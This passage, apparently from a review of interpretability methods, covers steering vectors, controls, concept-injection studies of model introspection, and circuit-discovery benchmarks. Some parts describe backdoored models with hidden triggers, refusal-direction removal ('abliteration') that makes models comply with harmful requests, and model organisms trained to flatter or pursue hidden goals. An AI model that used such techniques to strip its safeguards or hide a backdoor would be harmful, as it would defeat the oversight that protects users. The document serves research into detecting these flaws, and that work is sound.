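Finally, a researcher can specify the behaviour and let gradient descent find the vector. The weights stay frozen while the search minimises something like

Loss(v) = − Σ log p(y | x, h := h + v) + λ · KL

where y is the desired response to prompt x, and the KL term penalises departures from the model's usual predictions. According to Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, vectors from gradient descent steer better than differences of means and do less harm to the quality of the text. But the search accepts any direction that produces the response, whether or not the model ever uses that direction by itself.

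### Strength as a dose

The multiplier α means little on its own, because vectors and activations differ in length from one method or model to another. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared methods by the size of the change relative to the activation:

dose = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

If h has length 100, v has length 5 and α is 8, the dose is 0.4.

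They steered four models towards various topics on 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" They measured how often the intended topic appeared and how coherent the text was, meaning grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Both measurements are necessary because a model that writes "ocean ocean ocean" is on the intended topic but incoherent.

For simple topics, the best vectors came from reversing the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores, to find a change that raises the score of a chosen word. Probe directions and sparse-autoencoder features did worse. Steering often damaged coherence, and asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better combination of success and coherence than any interpretability method. For someone who only wants to control a model, steering is therefore worthwhile only if it works better than prompting, which is fairly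 easy. Researchers studying mechanisms have a different reason to steer, because a vector changes activations in a known way at a known place, while a prompt changes them everywhere.

High doses do damage partly because the model rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention module or MLP processes it. Suppose h has length 100 and the researcher adds a vector of length 100 at right angles to it. The sum has length 141, so rescaling reduces the stream's original contents to 71% of their former strength. An added vector of length 300 reduces them to 32%. This weakens the information about grammar and context that later layers need. A good dose-response experiment therefore looks for a range of doses that changes the behaviour without degrading the rest of the output.

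### From wrong answers back to right ones

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When researchers put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The researchers traced the change to attention. Harm-detecting features combined with refusal features to lower the attention scores on the correct answer, so the heads that normally pick it out no longer did. With the threatening sentence still in the prompt, the researchers then steered negatively on a single refusal feature. This raised the number of correct answers from about 62 to about 120, an accuracy of 93%.

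Weakening that one feature was therefore enough to undo most of the effect, which also means that the right answers had been available to the model all along. Adding the feature to the questions that carry no threat would test whether strengthening it is enough to cause wrong answers. It would also help to know whether the model got the same questions wrong every time, because its average of 48.1% is about what guessing would give on two-choice questions. A model that reliably picks the wrong answer to half of the questions would have about the same average as one that can no longer identify the right answer and guesses.

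In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models by subtracting the mean activations on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and deleting it made them comply with harmful ones.

Results like the first of these show that a vector is sufficient to produce the behaviour at the steering strength and in the contexts tested. Without steering, the model may still produce the behaviour by other means.

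Qin, Hua and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to work backwards from a behaviour to its cause. They studied backdoored models, which misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Knowing the misbehaviour but not the trigger, they learned steering vectors that produced the misbehaviour and compared them with labelled sparse-autoencoder features, hoping the labels would reveal the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. One likely reason is that many vectors lead to the same output, and gradient descent won't necessarily find the one the trigger creates.

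### Random directions as a control

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes. To test whether the direction of v matters, researchers add a random vector of the same length in the same place. A random direction in the residual stream is nearly at right angles to v, so it contains almost none of v's concept. One random vector isn't enough, because v could easily have a larger effect by chance. If v were no different from a random direction, the probability that it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random vectors would be 1 in 20.

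*Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 study of backdoors by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, shows what this control can detect. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed their refusal direction. Anyone who uploads such a model could also plant a backdoor. The study tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters.

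One study took its main steering direction from a probe that Anthropic published in 2024. The probe was built from a handful of simple questions and predicted almost perfectly when certain backdoored models were about to misbehave. As a steering vector, the direction worked no better than random ones. No single steering intervention turned off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. Without the random directions for comparison, a drop in misbehaviour might have been mistaken for success, because a model that can barely write will often fail to carry out its backdoor behaviour too.

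A direction built from the trigger itself did better. This shows that steering could affect these backdoors to some extent, which makes the probe direction's failure more informative. The trigger direction is little help in practice, because a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A model that can no longer write a good paragraph may still rank the right letter first.

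Intervening on a probe direction may fail to change a model's behavior because the model doesn't use what the probe reads. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models called 41–89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3–6% without it. The readings of truth probes shifted along with the answers, but removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0–13%. Another probe, placed where the model produces its answer, correlated with the answer at 0.82–0.94 but accounted for 1–18% of the effect.

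Random vectors of equal length are a weaker control than they seem, because they may disturb the model much less than a concept vector does. Ferrara (2026) makes this objection in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* and proposes matching the vectors on impact instead of length. Suppose a concept vector of length 10 moves the next-token probabilities by 20 percentage points in total and a random vector of length 10 moves them by 2. The researcher lengthens the random vector until it also moves them by 20. If the concept vector still has an effect that the random one lacks, general disturbance is a much less plausible explanation for that effect.

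### One direction, four tasks

Even a vector that outperforms its controls may not represent a single concept. Much steering work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt tested two claims that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, set out in 2024: that a vector's length along a feature's direction reflects the feature's intensity, and that the sum of two features' vectors represents both features together.

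Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single direction v and four strengths. At each strength, adding v steered an ordinary language model towards a different task and not towards the other three. Someone who tried only the strength that produced negative sentiment would have called v a negativity direction and expected a greater strength to make the text more negative.

In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered a model well for a different task. Their sum steered it for a third, unrelated task.

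A toy network shows that this takes nothing exotic. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of two steering vectors in the stream, and let three neurons drive three behaviours:

A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

B = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

C = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Adding one unit of the first vector alone sets A to 1 and leaves the others at 0. Adding one unit of the second alone sets only B to 1. Adding both sets C to 1 and leaves A and B at 0. A few more such neurons, with different thresholds, can switch one behaviour on at a strength of 2 and off at 3, and switch another on at 4. Every layer of a transformer has thousands of neurons with comparable nonlinearities, and a search by gradient descent can exploit them.

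An obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural, since Hewitt searched for directions with this odd property and a difference of means for sentiment might not have it. Hewitt answers that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely. A similar dispute concerns distributed alignment search, where a learned direction could work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Hewitt's vectors show how a network can respond to an added direction, but not that it uses one direction for four purposes on ordinary text.

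In a steering experiment, the only evidence for what a direction represents is how the model responds when researchers add it. A label such as "negativity" is therefore justified only for the strengths and combinations they tried.

A good deal of the linear view survives. Linear probes and additive steering often work well, and Hewitt accepts both facts. Some directions may be truly linear, since the results contradict only the claim that researchers can count on it for any direction. Even representations with a more complicated shape, such as the ring on which some models place the days of the week, can be open to linear readout. And for small doses, calculus guarantees something close to linearity wherever the network's output f is smooth:

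f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α (v · ∇f)

so doubling a small dose roughly doubles its effect. The approximation gives no guidance about how far up the dose it holds, and steering that visibly changes behaviour may well be beyond that point. The practical remedy is to measure the whole dose-response curve, with several behaviours on it, and to test combinations of vectors directly instead of assuming that their effects add.

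### Asking a model about an injected concept

In the experiments so far, researchers added a signal and watched what the model did. They can also ask the model whether it noticed the signal. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about introspection in people, with some connecting it closely with consciousness and others regarding it as an elaborate illusion, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). Conversation alone can't show whether language models introspect, because their training text is full of people describing their own minds and a model can imitate them. When researchers inject a signal, they know what they added to the activations and can check the model's report against it.

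Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised this test, called concept injection, in 2025 and describes it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). He tells the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. He injects a concept vector on only some trials. In one example, he made the vector by subtracting activations on an ordinary prompt from activations on a prompt in capital letters. When he injected it, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

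*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* defines introspection by four conditions. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate. The report must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The influence must run inside the network, which excludes a model that infers something is wrong from reading its own strange sentences. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, beyond simply being in it. For example, if an experimenter stimulates neurons that make a model say "love", and it answers "I am thinking about love", the stimulation may have produced the last word without the model representing that it was thinking about love.

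Asking the model whether it has an unexpected thought makes that shortcut harder, because steering it towards "love" doesn't in itself push it to answer "yes". The order of the reply matters too, because in the successful trials the model reported an injection before writing anything that might have revealed the concept.

Even at the best injection strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept on only about 20% of trials. Other Claude models did so less often. The production models gave no false positives across 100 control trials with no injection. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so sampling error does not explain the difference from 20%.

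Three further experiments looked at related abilities:

- Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of a sentence and asked the model both to repeat the sentence and to report its "thought". All the models did much better than chance, so the injected concept didn't simply replace the text.
- He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's mouth by writing the start of its reply. Asked about it afterwards, the model called the word an accident. When he injected a "bread" vector into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.
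- He asked models to write a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The activations then aligned with the aquarium vector. They aligned less when he told the model not to think about aquariums, though still more than at baseline.

The "bread" experiment is the most interesting because its question never mentions injection. The model's explanation of its own reply changed with a state found only in its earlier activations. A fairly simple mechanism could do this, such as checking whether the model had been likely to produce the word that appeared, and Lindsey allows for mechanisms that narrow. The experiment was most sensitive to an earlier layer than the others were, which suggests several small mechanisms rather than a general faculty of introspection. Lindsey also says that the experiments don't directly demonstrate the fourth condition, and that a model may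 invent details of a report, such as a claim that the injected thought felt intense.

### Explanations without introspection

The simplest rival explanation is that injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. Ferrara's review of the follow-up studies mentions evidence of this shift. Lindsey had checked for it by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and the models didn't start saying yes.

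That check can miss a general push toward "yes", because the answer to an easy factual question is hard to overturn. Let L be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and suppose that injection raises L by 4 on every question. If L starts at −10 for "Is the Earth flat?", it rises to −6, and the probability of "yes" is still only 0.25%. If L starts at −5 for "Do you detect an injected thought?", it rises to −1, and the probability goes from 0.7% to 27%. A count of the answers would show no effect on the first question and a large effect on the second. If the vector is still active after the model says yes, it can also lead the model to name the concept by making that word more likely. A better test is to compare L itself on questions where it starts at similar values.

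*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports an experiment that is harder to explain this way. The researchers injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only during an earlier part of the conversation, then asked the model about them. The model's written answers were denials. But when the researchers converted the residual stream at intermediate layers into token scores, they found clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last few layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection in AI might work raised its sensitivity to injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by 0.6%.

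The same study measured how much the model's responses revealed about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and a general tendency to say yes would give none. The responses revealed 0.61 bits without the extra information and 1.05 bits with it. This is at most a third of the maximum, but it is still good evidence that some information about the specific concept reached the responses.

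Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a subtler rival explanation. They accept that models can respond to injections, but question whether models respond to them as internal events. In their experiments, models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulation of their input. This suggests that the models detect anomalies in general, and would react the same way to a bizarre word in the prompt. The authors also examined an older test in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success on that test doesn't require access to the hidden states.

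An anomaly detector would still meet Lindsey's conditions of accuracy and causal dependence if the question is only whether something unusual is present. But it would fall short of self-knowledge, because the model wouldn't distinguish a strange state of its own from a strange text. A pure anomaly detector also can't name the concept, so a complete account has to explain both how the model detects something unusual and how it names the concept.

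### Sham trials in open-weight models

Ferrara ran the test with the most controls, on eight open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. He altered the residual stream, an attention head or a sparse-autoencoder feature while a model worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked it whether its computation had changed. On sham trials he asked the same questions but altered nothing. He also designed two comparisons, one with random vectors matched on impact and one with a separate copy of the model that was given only the visible output.

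Sham trials are needed because a model that always says yes detects every intervention. The standard correction comes from psychology. If H is the rate of "yes" when there was an intervention and F the rate on sham trials, then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. A model that always says yes has H = F and scores 0. With H at 20% and F at 1%, d′ would be about 1.5. Ferrara's main measure is the related AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen intervention trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5.

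Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the AUROC was 0.5007, which is about chance. However, a linear probe on the activations recognised interventions with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the intervention's strength. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same answer to the yes-or-no question, but it gave lower confidence after an intervention, and the confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.647. In *Latent Introspection*, the evidence of detection also faded before it reached the written answer.

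The null result needs careful interpretation. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5 whatever its activations contain, so a score very close to 0.5 may reflect a tendency to repeat one answer. Ferrara matched the random vectors on impact in only one model and exceeded the target in a second. The other six received vectors of a standard length, which may have been too weak or too strong for some of them. The largest model is also less than half the size of the Qwen model in *Latent Introspection*. The finding is firm for what these models say when asked, but larger models might answer differently.

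Training can supply the missing ability. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that learned through fine-tuning to detect and name a concept injected at a single token. Ferrara's trained model correctly identified all 100 interventions and all 100 sham trials, using directions absent from its training. So small models can learn to report on their activations, but ordinary training seems not to teach them to do so reliably. Such a model may have learned to detect only this kind of disturbance and still be unable to report accurately on its motives or reasoning.

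Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results the rival explanations could account for. It also examined a bias towards "no". Developers often train models to deny having mental states, so a model may answer "no" for reasons unrelated to what it can detect. The resulting low detection rate can hide an ability, just as a bias towards "yes" can make a model appear to have one.

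Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". He concludes that the other factors explain much of what looked like introspection, and that they weaken the general case for it unless one already expects training to produce it. This conclusion is strongest for open-weight models. The best candidates for real introspection are proprietary models such as Claude, and only people inside the companies can inject anything into them. Shiller thinks researchers with that access now have to show that their models are different. A reasonable way to test this would be to run sham trials, impact-matched random vectors and a comparison with strange inputs on the same Claude model.

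## What interventions inside a network can and cannot prove

Ablation, patching, alignment search and steering all put a network into an artificial internal state. If ordinary inputs never produce that state, the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often interventions create such off-distribution activations and when they matter.

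### Leaving the natural range

Their simplest example needs only two neurons. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take one activation at the right-hand edge, c + (r, 0), and another at the top, c + (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the right-hand activation into the top one gives c + (r, r), which lies at a distance of

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

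from the centre. Each neuron has a value that it often takes, but the combination is well outside the disc. This is the worst pair available. For two activations drawn at random from the whole disc, about one patch in ten lands outside.

Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the neuron axes avoids the problem. In such a box, any value of one neuron can occur with any value of the other. Neurons in trained networks are often correlated, so their activations rarely fill a box.

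The team also tested three methods on language models with seven or eight billion parameters: mean-difference patching, which adds a difference-of-means vector; sparse-autoencoder reconstruction; and Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search. For each method, they measured how far the altered activations were from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. All three methods produced larger distances than the baseline, which compared natural activations with other natural activations.

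Replacing an activation with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction displaced it even though nobody had edited a feature. An edit that changes a feature and substitutes the reconstruction therefore includes this displacement from the start. Researchers often make much larger changes. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

### When a departure matters

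Some departures from natural activations can't affect the result. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing downstream. A departure can also be harmless when later layers use only part of the information in the activation. For example, if they use only the sign of a particular coordinate, changing that coordinate from 3 to 0.5 doesn't change the network's output, even if the resulting combination of values never occurs naturally.

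Other departures produce the expected answer by an abnormal route. Grant and colleagues built a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if the sum of the three is positive. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which give sums of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both give 0. The third unit is inactive on all four.

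The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the sum rises to 0.5, so the network now chooses A. The whole 0.5 comes from u₃, which no natural input activates, so this result does not show that the vector captures how the network recognises A.

As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural class-A activations. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0 and the switch to A disappears. They take this to confirm that the departure from natural activations caused the switch. But the new point, the average of the two class-A activations, isn't natural either, and the network doesn't recognise it as A. The switch may therefore disappear only because the class has a gap in the middle.

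A departure can also have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. In an extension of the same network, the network can normally output a third class, C, only if a signal from the context exceeds 1. The patch lowers that threshold to 0.75. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would see the expected switch to A and miss this side effect. Testing the intervention in varied contexts makes missing such effects less likely, but nobody can test every context.

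### A penalty for unnatural activations

For alignment search, Grant and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. If a swap should leave one variable at 3 and another at 7, they collect natural activations from inputs where the variables have those values, and average them to get a target t. The penalty for the patched activation h̃ is

½‖h̃ − t‖² − ½ cos(h̃, t)

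and they add it, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual loss. In the seven-billion-parameter model, small weights reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a toy task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also transferred better to unfamiliar classes.

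The penalty reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and doesn't guarantee that a hidden pathway stays inactive. Its target is an average, which may be unnatural like the midpoint above. The penalty also requires natural examples of every combination of values. The standard dataset for the large model had few of these, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more. The penalty applies only to methods that learn how to intervene, so it can't help with others, such as zero ablation. They acknowledge that they have no general way to tell which departures are harmful.

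*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds on earlier work to provide a less demanding check. It measures how far a patched activation lies from normal ones, relative to their usual spread, and flags patches that are both distant and influential. A flag is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that a patch is unsound, because a sound patch may also have a large effect. The check can also miss a harmful patch that has no effect in the contexts tested.

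### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when every activation stays in its normal range, an experiment may leave more than one explanation possible. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applied this idea to networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations.

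Researchers studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every circuit by removing everything outside it, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates whose values always matched the activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

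They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could implement it. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". The researchers tested two candidates, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Between them, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

These totals make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because two circuits count as different if they differ by one connection, and a neuron that takes only a few values is easy to label in several ways. It is more troubling that two algorithms succeeded, because someone who had tried only one would have had a perfect score and no reason to doubt it.

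The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Nobody can do this count in a large language model. The problem might be milder there, but nobody has shown that it is.

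*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which the cause is easy to see. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the network's output perfectly. The table shows what happens when X is 0 and a researcher sets one component to 1.

| | Normal output | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 |
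|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the extra interventions identify the pair as the correct circuit. More prompts would never separate the three circuits, because all three are right on every prompt. Preferring smaller circuits would rule out the pair and leave the other two tied.

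Self-repair suggests that language models contain a lot of this kind of redundancy, and two components may back each other up in some contexts but not others. A researcher who doesn't know which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits can still report all those that passed, not just the one the search happened to return.

### Random networks as a baseline

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis tested many brain regions without correcting for the false positives expected by chance, so it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

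The equivalent for a neural network is to run the whole analysis on a copy with random weights. The copy has learned nothing, so any explanation found in it comes from the method or the input. Earlier studies used sparse autoencoders and found apparently meaningful features in transformers with random weights. Flexible non-linear maps can also align a proposed algorithm with an untrained model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. If T is the score on the trained network and the researcher repeats the analysis on B randomised copies, then

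p = (1 + number of copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which scores as high as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's own experiments apply the test to probes, not interventions. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 random copies at any layer. Random layers still pass on a good deal of information about which words are present, and the probe can learn sentiment from that. Some findings did pass the test. Probes for the coordinates of places did better in the final layers of a trained Pythia model than in copies with randomised layers, although the model's token vectors already contained much of the geographic information.

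Choosing a baseline for an intervention is harder, because a fully random network can't do the task, so a circuit has little behaviour to reproduce. Alternatives include randomising one block of layers or rotating the activations at the layer under study. Passing such a test is evidence that the method doesn't find equally good explanations everywhere, but the explanation may still not be unique. For example, in the network with two redundant components, the circuit containing only A could pass easily.

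### Conclusions that outrun the experiment

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often write as if they had ruled out such alternatives. Suppose adding a vector makes a model refuse more often on 200 test prompts. The experiment supports a conclusion about the vector's average effect on similar prompts. It doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to decide whether to refuse, that no other mechanism produces refusal, or that the vector will work against a new jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues would describe the vector as a means of control, and would want more evidence before calling it the model's refusal variable. Hewitt's finding that a single direction can steer a model towards four different tasks is another reason for caution.

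They examined 186 claims from 50 papers to estimate how common the mismatch is, placing each method and each claim on Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording that could imply a higher rung than the method reached. 41.1% of the scored claims were one rung too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit" for a behaviour, and 12.4% were two rungs too high, such as a probing result reported as what a model "encodes".

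The percentage depends heavily on how one reads a few words. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe can recover the information, and "the circuit" may mean the circuit they found. Excusing such wording lowers the figure to 47.0%. The study also ignored hedges, so it counted "may encode" the same as "encodes". Language models labelled the claims, and people checked 43 of them against the original papers. The models agreed moderately on the size of the gap. Joshi and colleagues say the figure measures the risk of misreading and shouldn't be used to dismiss the underlying findings.

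The ladder also doesn't fit some of these claims well. "This is the only circuit" is a claim about uniqueness, and a researcher could answer every counterfactual question about one prompt without establishing it. The argument is more convincing about alternatives and new prompts than about which rung a verb belongs on.

Nadaf found that a component's direct contribution to a model's output can be a poor guide to its causal effect. He studied two reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the final residual stream, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each component adds to it. When Nadaf patched the components, the rank correlation between contribution and causal effect was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Indirect effects and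 self-repair could both help explain the mismatch.

### Judging methods by what they can do

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a different standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses a safety problem, finds a measurable proxy task, and tries the simplest methods first. Its leading example is Anthropic's use of steering to make a model less aware that it was being tested, which improved the test without requiring a full account of the model.

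The team draws the lesson partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. For a long time it tried to make reconstructions more accurate at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how much accuracy would be useful. It learned more by testing predictions, such as the prediction that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. This proved mostly false, and the team moved resources elsewhere, though it still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

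Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real problem. Two internal explanations may fit the task equally well, and one may fail later. Both they and DeepMind's team cite similar results, in which classifiers built on sparse features fail on unfamiliar data. DeepMind's team takes this as evidence of the value of practical tests, which exposed a weakness that reconstruction scores had hidden. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training data never determined which features would generalise, and that researchers could have expected the failure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a usefulness test without a baseline can also produce false discoveries.

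The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests. DeepMind's team accepts that a stand-in task can mislead, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It also accepts tasks that test understanding, such as making a falsifiable prediction about a model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues don't dispute that steering and probing often work.

Joshi and colleagues and DeepMind's team disagree about what should justify confidence in untested cases. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which a result would transfer, and to use methods that provably recover the right variables if those assumptions hold. DeepMind's team would rather try the method in more settings, look for ways it could fail, and change the task when it no longer reflects the real problem.

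The pragmatic standard seems sufficient for someone who wants to reduce a behaviour in a model they can keep testing. If a vector works better than prompting and does little damage, it hardly matters whether the model uses that direction without intervention. It matters much more to someone concluding that a model has no hidden mechanism for deception, because the most worrying cases may be ones that no test can reproduce. Stating assumptions solves only part of the problem, because the assumptions can be hard to check. One of the proofs that Joshi and colleagues cite requires training data in which the concepts vary separately, and it is hard to know whether a large collection of text meets that condition for a concept such as honesty.

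### Networks with a known mechanism

A more direct test of a method is to try it on a network whose mechanism is known. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every step of the algorithm has a known location. However, compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and a method may succeed on them for that reason. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues therefore created InterpBench, a set of transformers trained to implement chosen circuits. Training uses interchange interventions to put each variable in its assigned place, and penalises any influence from components outside the circuit.

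For *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind to do the indirect-object task. They score a method by AUROC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection from outside it.

No one knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so there the benchmark compares each circuit's behaviour with the full model's. If m is the logit difference between the right answer and the alternative, faithfulness is

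f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(model) − m(empty circuit))

Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. They measure the circuit's distance from the model as the average gap between f and 1, so the best possible score is 0. Averaging over sizes prevents a method from gaining an advantage through a lucky choice of cutoff.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on hidden test data, and the table gives a selection. The counterfactual version of attribution patching uses activations from a matched prompt, while the mean version uses average activations. One version of EAP-IG averages derivatives over changes to the input, and the other averages them over changes to the activations.

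| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B: distance | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
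| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

All of the methods do far better than a random ranking, so they are finding something real. They do worse on the science questions than on the simple tasks that researchers have studied for years. Even the best AUROC, 0.81, leaves many errors. If 1,000 connections lay outside the true circuit, a connection inside it would, on average, rank below about 190 of them.

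The methods that best match a model's behaviour don't always best recover a known circuit. Attribution patching with mean values scores higher than the counterfactual version on the known circuit, 0.78 to 0.73, but its distance from the model's behaviour on GPT-2 small is almost ten times as large. This is expected if several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. The comparison is limited because it relies on one network with a known circuit, and because the distance scores all use counterfactual ablation, which favours methods that make the same replacement.

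The benchmark's second score, the average of f, is higher for circuits that perform better. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best entry scored 2.43, meaning that its circuits, averaged over sizes, favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the whole model does. The circuits scored this high because they left out components that weaken the model's preference for that name. Such a circuit may be useful for improving performance, but it is a poor account of how the model behaves.

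That entry, from one of three teams that submitted circuit methods, combined the scores of four existing methods. Another team recalculated each connection's score on resampled data and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. This method's distances on the indirect-object task were among the lowest, at 0.01 to 0.04, but its distance on multiple-choice questions in Llama was 0.45, higher than the 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. A method's success on one task seems to be a weak guide to its success on another.

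A separate track tests how well methods can locate a variable of a proposed algorithm in the network. Mueller and colleagues found that distributed alignment search did best, and that sparse-autoencoder features were no better than single coordinates of the activations. The shared task had one entrant in this track, which improved on the earlier scores by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps. The gains from the non-linear maps still need to be checked against a randomised copy of the model.

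## Training a known trait into a model

InterpBench and MIB test methods on networks with a mechanism that researchers chose in advance. Safety researchers similarly train a model organism to have a particular behavioural trait, such as flattering every user or pursuing a hidden goal, and then test whether a method can find it.
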